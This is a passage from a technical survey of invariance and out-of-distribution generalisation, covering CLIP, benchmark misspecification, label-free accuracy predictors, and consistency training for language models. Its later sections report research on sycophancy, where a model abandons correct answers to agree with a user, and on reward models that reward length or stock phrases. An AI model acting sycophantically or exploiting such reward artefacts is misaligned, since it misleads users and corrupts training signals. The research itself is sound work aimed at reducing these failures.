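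CLIP's training data come from the web and contain pictures in almost every style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tests how much CLIP's robustness depends on this variety. It separates pictures from LAION, a very large web collection, into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings, and trains CLIP models on controlled mixtures of the two. When trained on only one of them, CLIP generalised only about as well as models trained on ImageNet. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to changes of style therefore seems to come from having both kinds of picture in its training data.

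CLIP represents pictures and texts as vectors in a shared space. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how close each test picture's vector was to that of a caption with the correct label, such as "a photo of a bird". They calculated this *alignment score* before fine-tuning the model on several domains with a recent domain generalisation method, then checked the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

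The alignment score was a strong predictor of accuracy, which was close to zero for pictures with the lowest scores and nearly perfect for those with the highest. Teterwak and colleagues also tested a competing explanation, that a model succeeds on pictures that closely resemble one in its pretraining data. They compared each test picture with its nearest neighbour among 400 million web images, and this similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. Whether the model learned to connect a picture with the right word seems to matter more than whether pretraining included a similar picture.

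They then split five DomainBed datasets into well-aligned and poorly aligned pictures. On the well-aligned ones, current methods sometimes beat a model trained on the test domain itself. On the poorly aligned ones, all methods did poorly, and CLIPood, a recent method, was slightly worse than a combination of two older ones. So rising benchmark scores don't show that the methods have become better at handling unfamiliar data. However, the split doesn't measure only familiarity, because a picture can also have low alignment if it is ambiguous or mislabelled, and no training method can be expected to fix that.

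Starting every method from the same pretrained network makes the comparison fair, but it also reduces how much invariance can help. A CLIP model that already classifies photographs and sketches correctly can gain little from matching their features.

### Accuracy on the line

The studies described so far mostly assume that an invariance method that works will score higher on a benchmark. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) dispute this assumption in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They start from a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If one plots many models' accuracy on the training distribution against their accuracy on a new one, the points often lie close to a rising line. This is surprising if spurious features are a serious problem, because relying on them should raise a model's accuracy on the training distribution and lower it on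 the new one.

The first cow example shows how both observations can be true. A rule based on the ground is right 85% of the time in training, and a rule based on the animal's shape is right 80% of the time everywhere. If the ground rule is right 83% of the time in a new place, it is better than the shape rule in both places, and a method that discards the ground will score lower even though it does what its designers intended. Ignoring the ground improves the benchmark score only if the ground rule's accuracy falls below 80%. On the coast, where it is 10%, the ranking of the two rules reverses and the line disappears.

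Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark *misspecified* if its distribution shift doesn't make spurious features harmful. They derive conditions under which a shift does reveal reliance on such features, and show that when those conditions hold, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they applied this test to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and many of the image datasets failed it.

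The same article describes a case where the problem would be serious. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs from a dataset of X-rays in which many of the affected patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. On a test set with just as many tubes, the model could score well by detecting the tubes. But the patients who most need the model are undiagnosed and have no tube.

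Even when a test set contains harmful shifts, overall accuracy may not reveal them. Suppose 70% of the test pictures were taken inland and 30% on beaches. A new model raises accuracy inland from 80% to 90% and lowers it on beaches from 60% to 50%. Overall accuracy rises from 74% to 78%, so the new model appears to generalise better. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups using a method called OODSelect. In widely used benchmarks they found subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which models with higher accuracy in training did worse. A search for examples that break a pattern will always find some by chance, but the paper reports that these subsets are semantically coherent, which chance alone would not explain.

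Averaging over datasets can also hide large differences between them. In the published DomainBed study, with test-domain validation, IRM scored 9.9 points higher than ordinary training on Colored MNIST and 13.3 points lower on DomainNet. Its average over all the datasets was 1.8 points lower.

Current benchmarks also have few domains. *NICO Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that PACS, VLCS and Office-Home have four each and DomainNet has six. Holding out one for testing leaves three or five for training. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, even in a linear model, IRM can rule out only two spurious features with three training domains, and real photographs surely contain more.

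### Weak methods or weak tests?

This evidence may mean that the methods don't work, or that the tests don't contain the shifts the methods address. Colored MNIST is good evidence for the second reading, because its shift is severe and IRM clearly helps there if its settings are right. The second reading also explains why ordinary training is so hard to beat on datasets where everything a model learns in training remains useful.

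But it can't explain all the negative results. Wiles and colleagues built spurious correlations into their training data and removed them at test time, and IRM, CORAL and DANN still brought little improvement. Two features of the experiment make this result less decisive. The standard networks already trained on a reweighted sample in which rare combinations appeared more often, which directly counteracts a spurious correlation. And if colour defines the domain and most hearts are red, the class frequencies differ between domains, which is when matching features does harm. The result therefore counts more against feature matching than against invariance in general.

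The criticism of the benchmarks also risks making the methods' claims untestable. If a dataset counts as misspecified whenever ordinary training does well on it, no result could count against invariance. Salaudeen and colleagues partly avoid this, because their test measures how two accuracies are related across many models and doesn't require running any invariance method. Still, a dataset that fails their test can be informative. If the shifts in PACS or WILDS are typical of those a user will face, the lack of any benefit from invariance methods there is a practical reason to prefer ordinary training, whatever the cause. That result is of little use to a hospital worried about chest tubes.

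Showing that a test was unsuitable removes evidence against the methods, but evidence for them would have to come from controlled comparisons on datasets where spurious features do become harmful. The final version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* lists the few existing datasets that qualify and suggests looking for more in "natural interventions", events such as a pandemic that change many correlations at once. This would also partly meet Nastl and Hardt's challenge to advocates of causal methods.

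Better datasets, those without accuracy on the line, would make it harder to choose a method's settings. The standard way is to compare models by their accuracy in the training domains, which on such datasets is no longer a good guide to accuracy in the new domain. On Colored MNIST, this approach picked the wrong networks even though the search had produced better ones. To pass such a test, a method will therefore need to learn a useful form of invariance and recognise, from the training domains alone, when it has done so.

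## Predicting accuracy on new data from measured invariance

A hospital about to install a model often has plenty of its own unlabelled images. Several methods use such images to predict how accurate a trained model will be on them. One approach measures how consistently the model labels altered copies of each image, whether or not it was trained to be invariant.

### Neighbourhood invariance

Ng and colleagues use a set of small transformations, such as slight rotations. The transformed copies of an input x form its *neighbourhood*. If pⱼ(x) is the share of the neighbourhood that a classifier f puts in class j, the **neighbourhood invariance** of f at x is

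μ(f, x) = maxⱼ pⱼ(x).

Trying every transformation is usually impossible, so they draw a random sample g₁, …, g_N, which includes the transformation that changes nothing, and calculate

μ(f, x) ≈ (1/N) Σ 1[f(gᵢ(x)) = ŷ].

Here ŷ is the most common prediction among the N versions, and 1[·] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A model's score is the average over all test inputs.

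Suppose a model labels seven of ten versions of a photograph "cow" and three "camel". The measured invariance is 0.7, whether the animal is a cow or a camel. The calculation needs only the model's predictions, so it also works for a model whose weights and training data are secret.

If the transformations preserve the label, at most seven of those ten predictions can be right. In general, a model's accuracy on the transformed copies can't exceed its average neighbourhood invariance. A low score means that the model makes mistakes on those copies, but a high score doesn't rule out low accuracy. Ng and colleagues expect the score to predict accuracy on new data because an invariant classifier has, in effect, a smaller input space to learn. But that argument is about how much training data a model needs, so only experiments can show whether the score predicts accuracy in new domains.

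Using only a few versions of each input makes the estimate slightly too high. A model that chooses between two classes at random has a true value of 0.5, but with ten versions the estimate averages 0.62. This bias matters little when comparing models measured with the same number of versions. Ng and colleagues found only a small difference between using 2 versions of each input and using 100, and the number of test inputs mattered more.

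### Ranking 4,644 models

The study covers 4,644 models and 112,118 evaluations on over 100 pairs of training and test domains. The image models classify ImageNet photographs, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and similar datasets, or digits. One set of language models predicts the star rating of Amazon reviews, with each product category as a domain. Another set uses sentence pairs from ten genres of English and predicts whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

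The main alternative is *average thresholded confidence* (ATC). A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class. ATC uses labelled data from the training domain to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of examples above it equals the model's accuracy. The predicted accuracy in a new domain is the share of examples there that exceed the same threshold. For example, suppose a model is 90% accurate in the training domain, and 90% of its confidences there exceed 0.6. If only 70% exceed 0.6 in a new hospital, ATC predicts an accuracy of 70%.

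Ng and colleagues measure the quality of a ranking with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A τ of 0.72 means about 86% of pairs are in the right order. They also fit a straight line that predicts accuracy from the score, and report its average error in percentage points. In the table, neighbourhood invariance uses RandAugment for images and SSMBA for text. SSMBA corrupts part of a sentence and has a neural network reconstruct it. RoBERTa is a pretrained language model.

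| Task | τ, invariance | τ, ATC | Error, invariance | Error, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard shifts | 0.72 | 0.69 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet-A (pictures chosen because a network got them wrong) | 0.59 | 0.19 | 31.2 | 32.9 |
| CIFAR-10 and similar datasets | 0.77 | 0.54 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Digits | 0.64 | 0.68 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Reviews, small convolutional networks | 0.68 | 0.52 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
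| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Sentence pairs, small convolutional networks | 0.57 | 0.57 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 0.75 | 0.58 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Neighbourhood invariance usually ranks models at least as well as ATC, and sometimes much better. It is less useful for predicting the accuracy itself. Its average error on the standard ImageNet shifts is 12 points, which is large, and its predictions on ImageNet-A are nearly worthless. Ranking models requires no labels, but fitting the line that predicts accuracy requires labels from the new domain to calculate other models' true accuracies there.

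The measure did worse than ATC in several comparisons. On the ordinary ImageNet distribution, its τ was 0.85 and ATC's was 0.94. It was also worse at comparing language models with different architectures (0.59 against 0.66 for reviews, and 0.30 against 0.64 for sentence pairs).

The choice of transformation can matter more than the choice of method. On digits, erasing random patches gave a τ of −0.14, and flips and crops gave −0.32, because these operations often destroy the digit. Ng and colleagues suggest checking a transformation, without labels, by measuring how much it increases the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's output. In their digit experiments, the invariance measure stopped working once the average increase exceeded about 0.1.

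They also tested the language models on medical text, which is far from their training domains. For RoBERTa models on drug reviews, τ was 0.82 for neighbourhood invariance and 0.44 for ATC. On sentence pairs from clinical notes, the values were 0.46 and 0.35. For the small convolutional networks, both methods failed on the clinical notes (0.08 and −0.11).

In a simulation with even greater distances from the training data, Ng and colleagues trained 200 small networks to tell whether points lay inside or outside a 16-dimensional sphere, using only points near its north pole. τ fell to about 0 for test points a quarter of the way to the south pole, and was negative at the south pole. ATC behaved almost identically.

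### Combining consistency with confidence

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, propose a measure that also takes confidence into account. Let p be the model's confidence on a picture and p′ its confidence on a transformed copy. The **effective invariance** is

√(p · p′) if the predicted class is the same, and 0 otherwise.

If a model predicts "cow" twice, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, its effective invariance is 0.6. If both confidences are 0.3, its effective invariance is 0.3, even though neither the predicted class nor the confidence changed.

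Effective invariance includes confidence because models often spread their probability over many classes on difficult pictures. Two nearly flat sets of probabilities look alike, so a measure of their difference would make the model appear highly invariant. Deng and colleagues compared effective invariance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which AugMix minimises in training. On ImageNet's ordinary test set, the divergence had a correlation of −0.86 with accuracy across models (negative because a lower divergence means more invariance). On three shifted datasets, its correlation was between −0.30 and 0.13. Effective invariance had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy on all four datasets.

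Their main study covers 150 ImageNet models and eight test sets, including sketches, blurred photographs and ImageNet-R. They rotated pictures by 90, 180 and 270 degrees or removed the colour. The correlation between accuracy and effective invariance was at least 0.84 across these tests, after a rescaling that stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%. It was also above 0.9 for rotation in a separate set of 90 CIFAR-10 models.

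A hospital with only one model needs to know instead which data that model will work on. Deng and colleagues studied this with the corrupted datasets of ImageNet-C. For each of six networks, accuracy and effective invariance had a correlation above 0.9 across the corruptions. They did not test changes of geography, for which augmentation had helped little.

Average confidence alone did not correlate strongly with accuracy on the shifted data, and consistency alone correlated less strongly than the two combined. Effective invariance is therefore partly a measure of confidence, so not all of its success is evidence about invariance. For a network that is exactly rotation-invariant by construction, p and p′ are always equal, so the measure reduces to average confidence. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such networks may not follow the trend they found.

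### Predictors that use confidence, class frequencies or agreement

Most rival methods need only one prediction per input, instead of one for every transformed copy. *Difference of confidences* estimates accuracy on the new data by taking the model's accuracy in the training domain and subtracting the drop in its average confidence. Like ATC, it assumes that confidence and accuracy fall together.

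A model can also be confident while putting almost everything in one class. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore recommend measures that reward both confidence and variety. One is the nuclear norm. If P is the table of predicted probabilities for n inputs and k classes, the score is

‖P‖∗ / √(min(n, k) · n),

where ‖P‖∗ is the sum of the table's singular values. With two classes, a model that is certain of every answer and uses both classes equally scores 1. A model that always says "cow" with certainty scores 0.71, and one that always gives both classes a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5. The measure would therefore notice a constant classifier, which has a perfect neighbourhood invariance of 1. But if every animal in the new domain really is a cow, the nuclear norm would mark down a model for being right.

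*Confidence optimal transport* (COT) has a similar weakness. It calculates how much the model's predicted probabilities on the new data would have to move to match the class frequencies in the training domain. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), it assumes that these frequencies are about the same in the new data. A variant called COTT adds a threshold.

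Agreement methods compare several models. On many datasets, the share of inputs on which two models agree follows the same straight line between old and new domains as accuracy does. Calculating agreement requires no labels, so users can use it to find the line on which accuracy should lie. The method depends on that pattern holding, and it needs a collection of models even to evaluate one.

### Ten predictors on 29 datasets

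*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is an independent comparison of neighbourhood invariance with nine rival methods, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. The scores are Spearman rank correlations with true accuracy, which run from −1 to 1. The table gives some results for neighbourhood invariance and three of its strongest rivals.

| Dataset | Neighbourhood invariance | ATC | Agreement | COTT |
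|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| PACS (styles) | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| iWildCam (new cameras) | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| TerraIncognita (new cameras) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| RxRx1 (new batches of cells) | −0.54 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
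| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | −0.51 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds (waterbirds on land) | −0.19 | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CheXpert (ill female patients) | −0.79 | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

Yu and colleagues count a predictor as effective on a dataset if its correlation exceeds 0.7. Neighbourhood invariance is effective on 15 of the 27 image datasets, ATC on 17, and agreement and COTT on 18 each. Neighbourhood invariance is the best of the ten predictors on three datasets, including ImageNet-A, where it also beat ATC in the original study by Ng and colleagues. But its overall results are less favourable than in that study, which did not include medical images or datasets such as Waterbirds.

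The negative values are more worrying than the merely low ones. On Camelyon17, a hospital that chose the most invariant model would tend to get one of the less accurate ones. No predictor is reliable on every dataset, and the user can't tell from unlabelled images whether theirs is one where the predictor fails. The nuclear norm, which *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* found to be the most robust of 12 measures, passes the 0.7 threshold on only seven of the 29 datasets here. That paper did not test neighbourhood invariance.

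Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert to spurious correlations. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training data are women, so models confidently classify blond men as not blond. As a check, they applied five predictors separately to each of the seven categories of PACS, which are also subgroups but lack a strong spurious correlation. Neighbourhood invariance had a correlation of at least 0.76 with accuracy in every category. This fits their explanation, although PACS differs from the other datasets in many other ways.

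### Stable but wrong

The first cow example shows how a spurious feature can reverse the ranking. Suppose the transformations are small rotations and changes of brightness. Grass still looks like grass after each one, so a model that relies on the ground has a neighbourhood invariance of 1. A model that relies on the animal's blurred shape might classify some copies differently and score 0.9. On the coast, the first model is right 10% of the time and the second 80%. Only a transformation that changes the ground itself, such as repainting it, would reveal that the first model relies on the ground.

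Ng and colleagues assume covariate shift. This assumption is not enough to make the inference safe, because the cow example meets it if the whole photograph determines the label. But without such an assumption, no method that uses only unlabelled data can be safe. Two hospitals could have identical collections of images but different correct labels for some of them. Every label-free score would be the same at both, whatever the model's accuracy. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses this kind of argument for prediction sets, which list several possible labels for an input. It adds that restrictions such as covariate shift or label shift can make label-free guarantees possible.

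Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give a real example of stable errors. They applied six mild changes to images, such as a two-degree rotation or a little noise, and recorded how often each model kept its original prediction. A ResNet-18 with a newly trained final layer kept its prediction 91% of the time on both CIFAR-10 and a set of retinal scans, but its accuracy was 86.4% on CIFAR-10 and only 62.9% on the scans. The rotation left the tiny scans unchanged, but excluding it lowers the stability on them only to about 90%.

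Label shift explains part of the gap between accuracy and consistency, since the test scans contain the four classes in equal numbers and the training scans do not. Correcting for the class frequencies closed about 40% of the gap. Full retraining on retinal scans did not remove the pattern.

Kalita and Singh also tested whether stability can identify individual wrong predictions. They measured how often a correct prediction gets a higher score than an incorrect one, where guessing gives 50%. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, the average was 88% for ordinary confidence, 82% for a score combining stability with changes in confidence, and 70% for stability alone. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, stability was no better than guessing.

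Their explanation starts from the gap between a model's two highest class scores. A transformation can change the prediction only if this gap is at most √2 times the length of the change it causes in the list of scores. Predictions with a large gap therefore rarely change, and the gap can be measured without transforming the input. Measuring stability adds information only if transformations change wrong predictions more than right ones with the same scores, and on clean data the difference was small. Stability helped predict accuracy on images with added noise, where confidence was misleading, but not on unfamiliar kinds of shift.

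These results concern individual predictions on mostly familiar data, so they do not contradict the correlations across models. A score can be poor at identifying one model's mistakes but still good at distinguishing strong models from weak ones.

### Does raising invariance raise accuracy?

The correlations compare trained models, which differ in many ways at once. Deng and colleagues found that models trained on more data were both more invariant and more accurate, so the extra data could have caused both. To vary accuracy, Ng and colleagues trained some of their language models on partly random labels, which could easily also make the models' predictions less consistent.

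The choice of transformation supports the same interpretation. Exact rotation invariance protects accuracy only when the new data contain rotated versions of familiar inputs. Yet rotation invariance predicted accuracy on sketches and blurred photographs, which are mostly upright. This correlation seems more likely to arise because general competence produces both high accuracy and stable predictions than because stability under rotation helps a model recognise a sketch.

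*Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective* (2021) tests directly how raising a model's invariance affects its accuracy, by penalising differences between its predictions for original and transformed images. On CIFAR-10, invariance to cropping gave the highest accuracy and the smallest gap between training and test accuracy. For pictures of three-dimensional objects, invariance to viewing angle worked best. The benefit depended on choosing a suitable transformation and was measured on test data of the same kind as the training data.

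Other interventions have had conflicting results. AugMix's consistency loss lowered the error on corrupted images, but Moskalev and colleagues' penalty made a network more invariant and less accurate. A developer who used invariance to choose between the networks with and without this penalty would have chosen the less accurate one.

The score can also predict accuracy less well for models trained to be invariant. Ng and colleagues' τ was 0.76 among ImageNet models with standard training and 0.65 among those trained with augmentation or other robustness methods. In a smaller experiment with only flips and crops, the training made little difference. Yu and colleagues found a correlation on PACS of 0.83 for ordinary training and between 0.73 and 0.80 for four domain generalisation methods, including CORAL and mixup. In Deng and colleagues' study, 14 networks trained with strong augmentation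 or on adversarial examples followed the general trend on ImageNet-R but not on ImageNet-A.

Ng and colleagues advise users to check their estimates against a labelled test set. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, labelling just 100 randomly chosen images gives an estimate that is off by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for neighbourhood invariance on the standard ImageNet shifts. The same 100 labels can also be used to compare models, but not reliably when their accuracies are close.

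## Invariance training in language models

A language model that abandons a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one is relying on a spurious feature, much like an image classifier that relies on the grass in the background. Researchers have tried to remove this reliance with versions of the augmentation, consistency penalties and invariant risk minimisation described earlier.

### Rewording, reordering and irrelevant remarks

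Three common ways to transform a text are to reword it, to reorder the options of a multiple-choice question, and to add an irrelevant remark, such as the user's own guess. None of them should change which answer is correct. (Reordering changes the letter of the correct option, so a model should keep choosing the same option, not the same letter.)

It is harder to guarantee that a transformation preserves the label for text than for pictures. A rotation is a fixed formula, so someone who has checked that small rotations leave cows recognisable can apply them to a million photographs. Paraphrasing has no such formula. Another language model usually writes the new version, and each version can contain a different mistake. Small edits aren't necessarily safer, since replacing "rarely" with "never" can change a medical answer more than rewriting the whole paragraph. Ng and colleagues' text transformation,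 in which a network reconstructs a corrupted sentence, has the same weakness.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue against trusting paraphrases as training data, because a rewrite meant to change only an answer's style may also change its content, and because paraphrases don't reflect the variety of styles a model encounters in use.

Whether a rewrite preserves the label also depends on the task. *Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) uses eight kinds of rewrite meant to preserve meaning, including turning a statement into a question. "Cows eat grass" and "Do cows eat grass?" are about the same fact, but only the first can be true or false.

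Reordering the options is the safest of the three because it doesn't change their text, and it fails only for options such as "both A and B". Adding the user's guess leaves the question intact, but it can add evidence about the answer.

### Matching outputs or matching activations

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, proposed a simple way to reduce it:

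1. Give the model a question without any cue (the *clean* prompt) and record its answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, for instance that the user likes answer A (the *wrapped* prompt).
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the wrapped prompt.

The procedure needs no correct labels, because the model supplies its own targets. It therefore also makes the model's mistakes consistent.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that matches activations, the vectors a network computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Their loss is the average over layers and tokens of

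‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²,

where h is an activation of the model in training and h₀ the corresponding activation of the original model. Since h₀ stays fixed and differs between questions, the model can't reach a low loss by treating every prompt alike, which is how too large a penalty ruined IRM. The loss covers only the text that the two prompts share at the end, because matching every position made the model's behaviour diverge.

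Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could work. They copied the activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. This is about as good as possible, because the model gets 39% of the clean questions wrong. If those errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, it would pick the user's option 13% of the time by chance and avoid it 87% of the time.

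In the main experiment, they trained on questions from three datasets and tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Training and testing used the same kind of cue, so only the questions were new.

| Model | Avoids user's wrong answer: before | Matching outputs | Matching activations | Accuracy on clean questions: before | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
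| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two methods reduce sycophancy equally well. That is a fair conclusion for the four Gemma models, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five, the gain from matching activations was within the margin of error, and the method lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Neither method came close to full invariance. By the same calculation of chance errors, matching outputs closed 30% to 45% of the gap to a model that ignores the cue completely.

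The results also depend on where the training targets come from. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on clean questions fell to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model. Direct preference optimisation, which also trains the model against its old answer to the wrapped prompt, gave the best result on Gemma 2 2B (72.0%) but made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic (73.0%).

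Output invariance and activation invariance were nearly independent. In Gemma 3 4B, training the model to match outputs moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, and training it to match activations hardly reduced the output loss. A model can therefore learn to answer consistently without representing the two prompts alike. This is an example of what Lee and colleagues warned about, that models can behave identically for very different internal reasons.

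As Irpan and colleagues describe their training data, the user always prefers a wrong answer. A model could therefore learn to avoid whatever the user suggests instead of ignoring it, and either behaviour would score well on the test, which also uses only wrong suggestions. Chua and colleagues avoided this problem in training by choosing the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes correct.

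### Cues that were absent from training

In an experiment more important for OOD generalisation, Chua and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a single cue, the user's suggested answer, and tested it on that cue and eight others, using questions from different datasets. As a control, they trained the same model on its own answers to clean prompts.

The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two answers, it shows how often the model changed its choice.

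| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares mark the correct answers in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
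| Misleading pattern in earlier examples of bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average over the eight unseen cues, as reported | 43 | 38 | 27 |

This is good evidence that the invariance can extend beyond the training cue. Results improved by an average of 11 points over the control, and some of the largest improvements were on cues that look nothing like a user's opinion, such as the black squares. But the transfer is uneven, and Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern in it. There was no improvement over the control for the order of the answers, where it is easiest to be sure that the label stays the same. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore.

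Variety in training helped, as it did for corrupted images. Chua and colleagues reduced the bias from unseen cues by 37% when they trained with 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, but by only 20% when they used a single wording.

*Invariant Atoms* also studies unseen transformations, using newer models, but it tests representations rather than behaviour. Ahtesham and Zhong leave each language model unchanged and record its activations for a sentence, for rewrites with the same meaning and for edits that change the meaning. They then learn 256 directions in activation space that respond strongly to changes of meaning and weakly to rewording. Their score is the response to changes of meaning divided by the response to rewording, so a score above 1 means changes of meaning have the larger effect.

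To test transfer, they withheld two of the eight kinds of rewrite at a time, for example questions and passive sentences. The score for the withheld kinds stayed above 1 in all seven models, ranging from 1.13 to 3.32 when every sentence used the same directions and from 1.75 to 5.79 when a small network adjusted their strengths for each sentence. At the lowest score, a change of meaning had only 13% more effect than a rewording.

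The directions affect predictions. After an edit changed a sentence's meaning, removing the most active directions moved the model's output part of the way back towards its output for the original sentence. But because these edits changed the meaning, the experiment doesn't show that a model would give the same answer to an unfamiliar rewording. Directions found on one kind of text can also fail on another. Lee and colleagues cite a feature associated with refusing requests that researchers identified in chat-formatted text, but that didn't generalise to ordinary web text.

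### Reward models that ignore length and style

A **reward model** scores answers, and developers use the scores to train a language model to write better ones. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which answer people or another model preferred. In the standard version, the probability that the first answer is better is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ is the logistic function.

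Liu, Xiong and colleagues point out in *RRM* (2024) that if the preferred answer is longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can be 80% accurate just by counting tokens. A language model trained against this reward model then learns to write longer answers, so the training can itself cause a distribution shift.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides the causal remedies into those that weaken the influence of spurious attributes and those that strengthen the influence of the attributes that should matter. RRM is of the first kind. It borrows answers from other prompts and labels the new pairs as follows:

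- If only one answer belongs to the prompt, that answer wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie.
- If both belong to it, the original preference stands.

Combining each original pair with the answers to two other prompts yields eight new pairs of the first type and six ties. In the eight, length predicts the winner no better than chance on average, because an answer preferred in its original pair is as likely to be the off-topic loser as the on-topic winner. If length predicts 80% of the original preferences, it predicts only (0.8 + 8 × 0.5) / 9, or about 53%, of the nine labels that aren't ties.

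Liu and colleagues claim that training on these data removes the causal effect of such artefacts on the preference. This seems too strong, because a model could first check which answers are on topic and then, if both are, choose the longer one. That rule fits all the new pairs and 80% of the original ones. Experiments are needed to show whether training avoids this rule.

The next table compares an ordinary reward model with RRM, both based on Gemma 2 9B. The first four rows give accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models. The last three give results for language models trained with each reward model.

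| Measure | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| Difficult chat questions | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average length of answers, in characters | 2,416 | 1,723 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Win rate corrected for length | 33.5% | 52.5% |

The language model's answers became much shorter without winning less often, so the reward model must have relied less on length. In another test, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred training answers. When they used each reward model to choose the best of several answers, RRM less often chose one containing the phrase, although they had not specified which artefact the method should remove.

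The ties are the most direct training for invariance, but they contributed little. Without them, the length-corrected win rate was 51.7%, and the score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, was slightly higher. RRM also lost four points on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suspect that artefacts matter less in mathematics and programming, which would explain why RRM didn't improve there but not why it got worse.

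Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, concentrates on the attributes that should matter. A language model lists qualities such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these respects. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also sees pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question, with the tie loss

−½ [ln σ(r₁ − r₂) + ln σ(r₂ − r₁)],

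which is lowest when the two scores are equal. Nobody has to name the spurious attributes.

With Gemma 2 9B, Crome reached 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. RRM did not lose accuracy on reasoning in this rerun, so the earlier loss may depend on the training data.

The test most relevant to distribution shift is reWordBench, which applies 23 transformations to the test examples, including paraphrasing and adding irrelevant text or code. Crome had not been trained on these transformations, yet it did best on 21 of them. The benchmark had not been released, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it with advice from its creators. The table gives average accuracy from a second version of the experiment, in which a weaker model wrote the training data.

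| Reward model | Original examples | Transformed examples | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
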